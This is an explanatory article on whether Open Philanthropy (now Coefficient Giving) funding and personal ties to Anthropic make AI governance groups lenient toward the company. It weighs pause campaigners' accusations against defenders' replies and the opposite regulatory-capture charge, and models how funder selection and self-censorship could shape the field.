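# Do Open Philanthropy money and Anthropic ties soften AI governance groups? The capture accusation and the evidence

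## Who the accusers, the accused and the funder are

Campaigners who want to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems say many AI governance groups have become too lenient with AI companies, especially Anthropic. AI governance groups are the think tanks, fellowship programmes and advocacy organizations that work on laws, standards and company rules for advanced AI. The campaigners blame the groups' dependence on one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, and that grantmaker's links to Anthropic through family ties, friendships and job moves.

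Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, makes the accusation most bluntly. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025), she wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, though much of the quarrel still uses the old name. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started a foundation called Good Ventures, which then teamed up with GiveWell. The partnership began calling itself the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coefficient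 Giving*, and became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell and Coefficient are still linked through their boards. Tuna sits on GiveWell's, and Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient's.

AI is one of many causes that Coefficient Giving funds. It also pays for malaria work, farm animal welfare and campaigns to build more housing, and roughly half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 will go to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. It dates its first support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and says it "jumpstarted the field" (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

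Coefficient Giving mostly recommends grants that others pay. Its staff investigate an applicant and write a recommendation, and one of several legal entities then awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, an "action fund" that can lobby, donor-advised funds and the Good Ventures Foundation. An older page, Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, states that Good Ventures is the most common payer and that Tuna and Moskovitz account for most of the grantmaking and cover the running costs. Good Ventures has no full-time staff. It reports that in 2023 it paid $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in other grants.

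A think tank that applies for money therefore deals with Coefficient's programme officers, while the money usually comes from a married couple it may never meet. The couple hold two of the four seats on the board that governs the grantmaking staff. They can also refuse to fund an area, as in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the surprise. An allegation that "Open Phil" protects Anthropic could refer to the staff or the couple, and it should specify which, because their possible motives differ. A programme officer might have friends at the company or hope to work there, while Moskovitz was an early investor in it.

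Coefficient sought more donors when it changed its name. It directed over $100 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. Some of the next money may come from people at Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be a main channel for their giving. In that interview, chief executive Alexander Berger said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," which TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* also reports. His description fits the past, since a Facebook fortune has supplied the great majority of the roughly $7 billion so far, but it may fit less well once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

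### The groups under accusation

AI governance groups write research for officials, comment on bills, draft standards and train people who later take government jobs, but they cannot make rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, studies AI and national security for American policymakers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, does research and trains newcomers to the field. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy paid for its early cohorts. The Center for AI Safety does technical research and campaigns publicly.

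*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey by Campos and Schiff, describes this world as an elite-led project with few of the features of a mass movement, and traces part of its rise to a close relationship with major donors. It grew out of online communities devoted to clear reasoning and out of effective altruism (the "EA" of Elmore's title), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career. Elmore herself organized effective altruists at Harvard for years before she concluded that they had become part of the problem.

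Campos and Schiff write that people in the field have pushed for regulation, transparency measures, independent auditing and export controls. Luke Muehlhauser, who handles AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar list in a forum post (*lukeprog's quick takes*). He credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people working for years behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies and controls on chip exports. He thought public argument was a small part of the work. A funder who held this view would be unenthusiastic about street protest even if Anthropic did not exist, which makes it harder to infer motives from the list of grants.

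### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, now chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, now president, and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells the Claude models and presents itself as the developer that takes the dangers of AI seriously. Its founders argued that nobody can study the safety of the most advanced systems without having them, so a careful company should keep its own systems close to the most advanced. In the early days, Dario Amodei added that the company should not race ahead of other developers.

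The best-known expression of this stance is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as AI capabilities become more dangerous. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell and former head of Open Philanthropy, now works on its design, according to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In early 2026, critics complained that the policy's latest revision had dropped what many readers had taken for a promise to pause if risks crossed certain thresholds.

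Anthropic draws most of this criticism, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind build comparable systems, because people who fear an AI catastrophe work at Anthropic, fund it and are married to people there. Joe Carlsmith, for example, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job at the company while putting a significant probability on AI destroying humanity's whole future. Pause campaigners find that damning, but many people in the governance groups consider it a familiar and defensible bet.

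### The pause campaigners

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has since opened chapters in many countries. The name echoes a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a pause on training the largest models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

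PauseAI US is a separate organization, registered in California in January 2024. Elmore, who runs it, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she describes PauseAI US's work as public education, lobbying and grassroots organizing for a treaty. She put its 2025 budget at $440,000 and its staff at three. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls such grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, though Gates used to run one.

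The two organizations have since fallen out. By early September 2026 PauseAI had formally disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, in an email shared in the forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The email condemned attacks on people's character and asked campaigners to criticize actions instead. Elmore's statement that Open Philanthropy staff lied to her breaks that rule, but a complaint about who pays whom does not. Several people who replied to the post thought the rule absurd, because judging character is how a community holds its members to account. The pause campaigners therefore do not all make the same accusation, and Elmore's allegations are not necessarily PauseAI's.

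### How a pause differs from what most governance groups have sought

A transparency law makes a developer publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. In an audit, outsiders check whether the company did what it promised. Standards give everyone a common way to test a model or secure a data centre. Under all of these, the company may still train its next, stronger model if it meets the conditions.

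PauseAI's (2024) proposal would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless somebody can guarantee their safety. The ban would cover any model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Large training runs and the release of new models would need approval from an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and set up by a treaty among all members of the United Nations. Inspectors would look for secret runs by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and visiting data centres. Under the proposal, such training should never resume if nobody solves the safety problem. Several companies had passed the GPT-4 threshold by the time PauseAI (2025) reworded the demand to cover "the most powerful general AI systems".

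The two camps' positions partly overlap. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) described promoting a framework that included a commitment to pause development and deployment if protections were not ready when the warning signs appeared. Critics doubt that a company would ever carry out such a pause. In the autumn of 2026 the Center for AI Safety agreed to deliver to lawmakers Team Human's statement *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". A group's refusal to use the word "pause" is therefore weak evidence of softness. It is more useful to ask what the group would forbid a company to do, and when.

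### What "capture" means, and what a conflict of interest does not prove

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulators. In the 1950s political scientists noticed that American commissions set up to restrain an industry tended to end up protecting it. The economist George Stigler made the best-known version of the argument in 1971, claiming that industries seek out regulation and usually get it designed and run for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under their test, regulation is captured only if the industry's deliberate actions repeatedly shift it away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

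An AI governance group is captured if it is meant to check the industry but serves it or goes easy on it because of money, ties or career prospects. Most of the difficulty is in showing that these are the cause. A think tank that opposes a pause because its researchers believe China would ignore one is not captured, even if they are wrong.

Nonprofits differ from regulators in several ways that affect the capture accusation. Critics can compare a regulator's conduct with its duties under statute, but a nonprofit writes its own mission and can rewrite it. A captured nonprofit can only give weak advice or keep quiet, and silence leaves few records, unlike the weak rules a captured regulator issues. The alleged effect also doesn't require Anthropic to pay a governance group, only that the funder, or people close to the funder, care how Anthropic fares. This would often fail Carpenter and Moss's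 test for capture, since the company need not have done anything. Finally, a country usually has one regulator for a given industry, while anyone can start a rival think tank, though this difference is smaller if most of the rivals apply to the same funder.

A conflict of interest is a personal or financial stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, has said he has one, and said in 2023 that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing it. The disclosure gives listeners reason to check his thinking, but it doesn't show that his thinking is bad or guarantee that it is sound.

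Suppose a grantmaker whose spouse works at Anthropic and holds shares in it rejects an application from a protest group. The shares could explain the decision, but so could a weak application. The conflict of interest makes the first explanation somewhat more likely than it would be for a grantmaker with no such tie, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Better evidence would be how the same person treated similar applications that posed no threat to Anthropic, or how grantmakers without the tie judged this one.

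The accusers also have stakes. Elmore's post, for example, ends with an appeal for donations and a target of $1 million for 2026. Her fundraising does not refute what she says about Open Philanthropy, just as Karnofsky's marriage does not refute his case for company safety policies.

### Timeline

- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces a grant to OpenAI.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
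- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- January 2024: PauseAI US registers as a California nonprofit.
- 2024: Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.
- January 2025: Karnofsky joins Anthropic, by the dating of the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*.
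- 18 November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- November 2025: Carlsmith moves from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.
- By early September 2026: PauseAI disendorses the leadership of PauseAI US.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq after a record offering of $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

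## What pause campaigners allege

The mildest version of the accusation is that people with money, friends or a spouse at Anthropic may judge the company too kindly. Some campaigners go further and say that AI governance groups hold back criticism because they depend on a funder with those ties. Elmore and a few others say Open Philanthropy declines to fund pause work to help Anthropic.

Campaigners often shift between these claims, though each needs different evidence. A marriage or a shareholding is enough to establish a risk of bias. Showing that groups keep quiet requires knowing what they would otherwise have said, and showing that the funder acts on Anthropic's behalf requires knowing why it made its decisions.

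### Ties and the risk of bias

Michael Dickens, a researcher and donor in the effective altruism movement, made the milder case on LessWrong, a forum used by much of the AI safety community. Until about a year earlier, he had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for careful charity analysis. He still thought it was probably good on other causes, but he no longer trusted it on AI safety. He wrote that it was reluctant to do anything to stop the AI companies or to fund people who were trying to. Moskovitz had money in Anthropic, and the funder's employees might also gain from faster AI. Dickens was also troubled by friendships between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, because he agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friends are often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

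Moskovitz's investment is documented, but Dickens inferred the reluctance from what Open Philanthropy had and hadn't funded. He named no employee who stood to profit and did not claim that any particular grant would have been decided differently without the ties. He presented the whole charge as an impression. In that form it is hard to dispute, but it doesn't indicate how large the bias is.

People at Anthropic have made the ties look worse by playing them down. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes a *Wired* article in which Daniela Amodei called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term", although she is married to Karnofsky. Her remark is evasive, but a company might also talk this way about a harmless association that had become bad for its image.

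### Groups that keep quiet

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Dickens that he agreed and that the problem was broader. He said Open Philanthropy never tells grantees what to avoid, but gives those who don't work it out less money each time, or none. He thought telling Anthropic that it harms the world and should stop was "slightly risky", while mixing praise and criticism without a firm stance was fine. He labelled all this speculation and added that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about criticism of AI companies. He also had a stake, since he listed his own organization, Lightcone, among those that could no longer get Open Philanthropy money.

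Habryka attributed the caution mainly to Moskovitz's reputation and involvement in Democratic politics, which is awkward for the campaigners. If he is right, groups may well watch what they say around their funder, but Anthropic may have little to do with it.

Another commenter in the same discussion said Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers in plain terms, on the grounds that the messengers were too inexperienced. The commenter attributed the funder's enthusiasm for model testing and company safety policies to a bias towards trusting the companies, but also thought its staff might simply see a wider range of ways AI could turn out, and credited them with building the field.

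Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, responded to the concerns about silence with a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticized leading AI companies. Habryka checked the list and questioned whether some of the people on it had any connection to the funder. Muehlhauser conceded that he had included two of them by mistake, because they worked for the news project Future Perfect and Open Philanthropy had never funded the project. The remaining examples rule out a general ban on criticism, but they can't show how much criticism people withheld.

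### A funder that acts for Anthropic

Elmore's explanation of why Open Philanthropy would not support her has changed over time. In 2024 PauseAI US competed in a donation election, in which users of the Effective Altruism Forum vote on how to divide a pot of money. Elmore told voters that Open Philanthropy "will not fund us for political reasons". She advertised her group's independence from both the AI companies and Open Philanthropy, but did not cite Anthropic as the cause. "Political reasons" could cover a dislike of protests, worries about lobbying, or the concern for Moskovitz's image that Habryka described.

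By late 2025 Elmore had settled on a motive, writing in a post that the staff had lied to her in 2023 because they served Anthropic's interests. In a reply under that post, she said they wanted Anthropic to win. She gave her fullest account in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shapira is a member of PauseAI US, but he pushed back on several of her attacks. Elmore told him that Open Philanthropy's technical safety work had become a way of recruiting people, most of whom end up in the industry. When Coefficient Giving hired Ben Goldhaber from the research group FAR AI, she had asked on Twitter whether this was its "latest attempt to gather talent for Anthropic". She also said that Open Philanthropy privately calls Anthropic "our player", and that Moskovitz gave either $500 million or $700 million to start the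 company. She named no source for the phrase or the sum.

Karnofsky's marriage and his job at Anthropic are on record, as is Carlsmith's move, which Elmore calls selling out. The claim that the funder trains researchers to staff Anthropic is an inference from where they later work. It could be correct, but a funder that only wanted more safety researchers would also see many of them leave for companies, which have the models and pay well. Elmore's statement that the staff lied for Anthropic's sake is an assertion about motive. She may have understood this only later, as she says, but most of what she says she learned later concerns ties and career paths, which would give the staff a reason to protect Anthropic but don't show that they did. The phrase "our player" would be much better evidence if someone who had heard it said where and when.

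An exchange on LessWrong shows how hard this theory is to test. A user who worked at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked for concrete actions suggesting that Open Philanthropy's plan was anything other than to help Anthropic win the race. Another user cited its grants to MATS itself, to the nonprofits Redwood Research and Palisade Research, and to Sam Bowman's group at New York University. The questioner replied that many MATS scholars go to Anthropic, that Bowman now works there, and that Palisade's most influential project had been aimed at Meta, a competitor. The questioner conceded only that the other user might be right about Redwood.

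The questioner would accept a counterexample only if it could not plausibly form part of a strategy to get Anthropic to advanced AI before its rivals. Hardly any safety grant could meet that condition, because Anthropic hires from the whole field and any finding that AI is dangerous can be good publicity for the company that talks most about danger. Redwood has since investigated OpenAI's rogue agents while funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A believer in the theory could count that in its favour too, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. A fairer test would be whether the funder pays for work that damages Anthropic in particular. The questioner raised this in public while working for a programme on the list of grantees.

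### Ellen's history of Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen, a longtime organizer of the research programme AI Safety Camp, has written the most detailed set of accusations, which he acknowledges is not a balanced analysis. He alleges that the AI safety community gave Anthropic money, recruits and approval because its founders promised to put safety first, then never checked whether they had kept that promise.

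Ellen begins his account before Anthropic existed. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he describes how Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, although some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually. Several people who later founded Anthropic worked on that model or on the research that showed how reliably larger models improve. Ellen concludes that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. The roles are documented, but Ellen himself calls the number of years a guess.

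Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, invested $500 million in non-voting shares. Ellen calls this by far the largest of these investments, which makes it very doubtful that Moskovitz gave $500 million or more to start the company, as Elmore told Shapira. Ellen also says, without giving a source, that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

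Tallinn's case complicates the theory that Anthropic's investors protect it. He invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Elmore named in late 2025 as one of PauseAI US's funders. He has therefore helped to pay for a group that wants to stop Anthropic's work, though his example doesn't rule out that other investors protect the company.

Ellen's strongest material concerns lobbying. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue them before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected to that early enforcement and preferred to hold companies liable after a catastrophe. It gave the bill lukewarm support after legislators amended it, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but he also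 recommended a national transparency standard and said that state laws should be narrow. Ellen reasonably infers from this that Amodei wanted the federal government to block any state law as demanding as SB 1047.

He suspects that Anthropic warns about dangers it can address cheaply and passes over those that would cost it contracts or revenue, but he admits that he isn't very confident about this motive. Nearly all of his history is about the company, so using it to accuse governance groups would require showing that they knew about the lobbying and excused it.

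### The reply that people simply disagree

Defenders of the funder and the governance groups say the campaigners have mistaken disagreement for corruption. A reader of Elmore's late-2025 post thought sensible people would disagree widely, even without a conflict of interest, on uncertain questions such as how the public would receive a pause movement, how much useful safety work people can do inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is.

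Muehlhauser's stated views fit this. He has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all power over their future, although he is more agnostic when he gives weight to other people's opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky says flatly that everyone would die. Muehlhauser thinks they differ mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody understands yet, and he played down social pressure as a reason for the difference. He also said that people who hold Yudkowsky's view should argue for it loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest obstacle is a lack of political will.

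Karnofsky is worried too. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, though he gave roughly even odds that things will go well even if humanity stays reckless. He also rejects the common view that every company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, a careful company that stopped alone would mostly leave AI development to others that don't want to slow down. Carlsmith made a tentative case for joining Anthropic, saying that working there "might be the best way" for him to help and that this was plausible enough to try.

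Elmore has heard these arguments many times and calls them the "Anthropic defense", after the defendants at Nuremberg who said they were following orders. People at the company say they have to build dangerous AI because things would go worse if they didn't. She told Shapira that they are free to imagine whatever suits them, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. She also rejected the reader's list. She thinks people in effective altruism assume that safety work means staying on good terms with the companies, and that most of their objections to a pause come from fear of losing reputation and access.

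She has a point that arguments about what would otherwise happen are easy to bend to suit a conclusion. But her answer would dismiss good arguments against a pause as easily as bad ones. The ties are also ambiguous, because they could result from the belief that campaigners say they caused. Someone who came to believe years ago that a careful AI company was the best hope would naturally invest in one, make friends there and perhaps take a job.

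Opinion within effective altruism is more mixed than either side usually implies. In one survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI and another 26 percent wanted some form of pause immediately. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. Those results are hard to reconcile with Elmore's portrayal of a movement captivated by Anthropic. But campaigners can fairly ask why the movement's largest funder has shown so little interest in a halt when two in five users want one.

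### The opposite accusation

Opponents of AI regulation make the opposite accusation against many of the same people. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about the dangers of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety procedures, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest companies. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor example of a law that hurts start-ups.

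Sacks was attacking a company, but in September 2026 others extended the charge to the groups around it. Public attention to AI risk had jumped that month after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, granted that when AI companies talk about doom, people can reasonably suspect them of marketing and regulatory capture.

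A week after the resignation, Kevin Bass, who comments on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. He starts with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that Amodei had proposed as an outside evaluator. Bass says that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion some 16 months later, and that the foundation is the main funder of the whole "Anthropic Network". He says the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which places journalists who write about AI risk. In his account, as the shares rise, there is more money for frightening articles and then for the evaluators who promise to deal with the fear.

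Bass overstates his case when he says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, because a grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a salary from that company. It is also unclear from what insiders have said how much METR depends on Open Philanthropy. Habryka wrote that METR had been trying to avoid its money because of conflicts of interest, while another commenter in the same discussion counted METR among Open Philanthropy's main technical grantees.

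The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a similar loop of companies, donors, evaluators and subsidized journalists, and compares it to what the foundation calls the censorship industry. Much of the report is about an OpenAI adviser who once proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account. It also faults METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, which has no bearing on how well METR tests models.

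These critics have interests too. Sacks, a professional technology investor, held a government post from which he could shape AI policy directly. Elon Musk, who supported him, owns a competitor of Anthropic. 404 Media remarked that the argument would be more convincing from people who did not already have a better way to influence regulation through their work for the president. Bass worries that fear of AI will slow American companies until China wins, so he has a political reason to discredit the people spreading it. Investors and executives have also funded the same cause through the political committee Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee started with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. They also found that by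 October 2026 it had gone a quarter without new donations, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Neither Bass nor the foundation has any known link to Leading the Future.

### Where the accusations clash and where both could hold

Bass and the pause campaigners draw opposite predictions from the same shareholding. Bass expects groups that depend on Anthropic's success to exaggerate the danger of AI, while the campaigners expect them to play it down, at least where Anthropic is concerned. The shareholding alone doesn't show which prediction is right, because it doesn't show whether alarming or reassuring public statements raise the share price.

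The critics disagree most directly about public alarm over AI. Bass believes that talk of extinction is good for Anthropic's business, which would mean that PauseAI has been giving the company free advertising. Elmore believes that an alarmed public would shut the company down. SB 1047 also counts against Sacks's claim that Anthropic is trying to burden its rivals with regulation, because the company worked to weaken the bill, which was the strictest on offer.

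Both accusations could still be true of the same rules, if those rules suit Anthropic and leave it free to build its next model. Anthropic already publishes a safety policy, so a law requiring every large developer to publish one would demand little new work from it while binding its less careful rivals. Mandatory outside testing could work the same way if the testers were people Anthropic already dealt with. Sacks would object that such rules entrench the company, while Elmore would object that they don't stop it. Supporters of both camps have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and of "self-serving regulation". The signatories include Guillaume Verdon, who champions faster AI development, and Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt.

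A governance group that favours transparency laws and outside testing might be trying to help Anthropic, or might think these are the best rules it can get. Its position on halting AI development would be better evidence of its motives, though Anthropic's own position on that has shifted. In 2026 the company said, in a passage quoted in *akash's shortform*, that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt the most advanced AI development. It also promised research on how to verify such a pause. Supporting the ability to pause doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and a short pause might even suit whichever company was ahead when it began. PauseAI's proposal is much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's interests, because it could keep the company from ever training a stronger model.

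## How money and ties could change a policy position

Suppose a think tank depends on grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and it opposes PauseAI's treaty. The money may have changed its researchers' minds, or they may be hiding their real opinion to keep the grants. Open Philanthropy may also have chosen them because they already opposed a treaty. Friends at Anthropic, or the hope of a job there, could have softened their position without any grant. Each explanation would produce different evidence.

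### Funder selection

A funder can tilt a field toward its views without changing any group's mind, by backing groups that already agree with it. Philosophers of science have described this problem in industry-funded research. Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, using medical history and formal models, that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. They assume only that researchers use a variety of methods and that the field rewards merit, conditions most scientists would call healthy.

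*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how a company can influence research by choosing whom to fund. Scientists pick their methods and questions for their own reasons, and some of those choices tend to produce results that suit an industry. The company identifies those choices and funds the scientists who already make them. Their methods may be sound. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) adds a feedback loop in which grants help researchers publish, publications help them get promoted, and the favoured researchers end up in prestigious posts from which their outlook spreads.

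In AI governance, beliefs about how policy gets made play the role that research methods play in these studies. One founder wants to draft standards with officials, while another wants to organize protests. If a grantmaker consistently prefers the first approach, after ten years the field will be full of people who draft standards. Unlike the companies in the studies, Open Philanthropy has no product to defend, but a funder's preferences tilt a field whether they are sincere or selfish.

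If the funder only chose groups whose views it already liked, those groups should have held the same views before their first grant and should keep them after their last. Applicants the funder turned down should also keep their views.

A simple comparison can be misleading. In an invented example, 40 of 100 governance groups favour a pause, and a funder backs 20 percent of those 40 and 60 percent of the other 60.

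| | Funded | Unfunded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour a pause | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Do not favour a pause | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Share favouring a pause | 18% | 57% | 40% |

Among these groups, the unfunded ones are about three times as likely to favour a pause, entirely because of how the funder chose which groups to support. None of them changed position, but a campaigner who surveyed them might conclude that the grants had bought opinions.

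The same table could also result from funder influence, meaning that a group says or does something different because of who funds it or who might. Suppose 57 of the 100 groups originally favoured a pause, and the funder picked its 44 grantees without regard to their views, so that 25 of them were pause supporters. If 17 of those 25 then dropped the idea to please the funder, 8 supporters would remain among the funded groups and 32 among the unfunded. A survey taken afterwards would give the same numbers under either explanation, so only dated evidence of what the groups thought before they had the money could distinguish the two.

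Even if no group changed its position for money, selection can change which views people hear. If each funded group in the example employs ten people and each unfunded group two, the pause groups have 144 of the field's 552 staff, or 26 percent, though they make up 40 percent of the groups. An official who takes meetings with whoever asks will then hear the case for a pause less often than the spread of opinion among the groups would suggest. If the founder of a new group notices who got grants and leaves the pause out of her plan for that reason, selection among existing groups has also influenced a new one.

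Adding more donors may not remove this bias. Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make it worse unless the funding comes with further restrictions. A likely reason is that a new donor who rewards past success will reward the people whom the first donor made successful.

### Self-censorship and the choice of topics

A researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop training new models might instead write only that it should publish more about its safety tests. Fear of losing the grant is enough to cause this, even if the funder doesn't ask for it or want it. Signs of this would include researchers who are blunter in private than in print, criticism that softens before a renewal decision, and people who speak up after they leave or once the group finds other money.

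Groups that only hope for a grant also have reason to be cautious, so comparing funded groups with unfunded ones could understate the funder's influence. If both soften their positions, a study would find little difference between them. Groups that have decided not to take the money, or have given up on getting it, would make a better comparison, but they tend to be unusual in other ways.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions that many top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source such as Good Ventures. This is partly because a group's donors affect how officials see it. An organization working on European policy, for example, benefits from having donors who are recognizably European. But a group with several donors can also take a position that one of them dislikes with less risk to its budget.

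Grants can change what a group works on without changing what it believes. When this is done deliberately, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call it "industrial distraction". Coca-Cola paid for research on inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research linking asbestos to lung cancer. The research was often real and even important, but it drew attention away from sugar and cigarettes. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) likewise found that studies with industry ties were biased in their choice of topics.

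AI grantmakers advertise for the projects they want to fund. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving asks for policy work in neglected countries, better model specifications (documents that set out how a model should behave) and information security for AI developers, among other things. The policy work could include campaigning for a pause, but the other two projects are based on the assumption that companies will keep building models. A founder who answers such a call may still favour a pause but spend her time on other work. If this were happening, groups would change what they work on after a call goes out but keep their positions on the questions they worked on before.

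Very few people choose these topics. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and most of that money is waiting for guidance from a tiny number of advisers. If those advisers share a blind spot, the field will probably have it too. Coefficient has asked other donors to correct its own blind spots.

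### Friends, jobs and shares

The blog essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* imagines an oil industry that socializes the way AI does. Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg perhaps gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. The comparison is exaggerated but has some basis. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

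Most people find it harder to call a friend reckless than a stranger, and they hear the friend's side of the story first. If friendship softens criticism, a group's leniency should depend more on whom it knows than on who funds it. Groups with friends at Anthropic would judge OpenAI more harshly for the same conduct, whoever funded them. Criticism should also become easier once a relationship has broken down. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy no longer minded people criticizing OpenAI because the fight over Sam Altman's firing had already ruined its relationship with the company.

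Career prospects could have a similar effect on people who have no friends at Anthropic. Habryka has estimated that around 55 percent of the safety talent in effective altruism works there. He based the figure on his own spreadsheets and his own weighting of people's ability, and at least one other forum user doubted it. Even if the true share is much lower, a young researcher who makes enemies at the company loses access to a large part of the job market.

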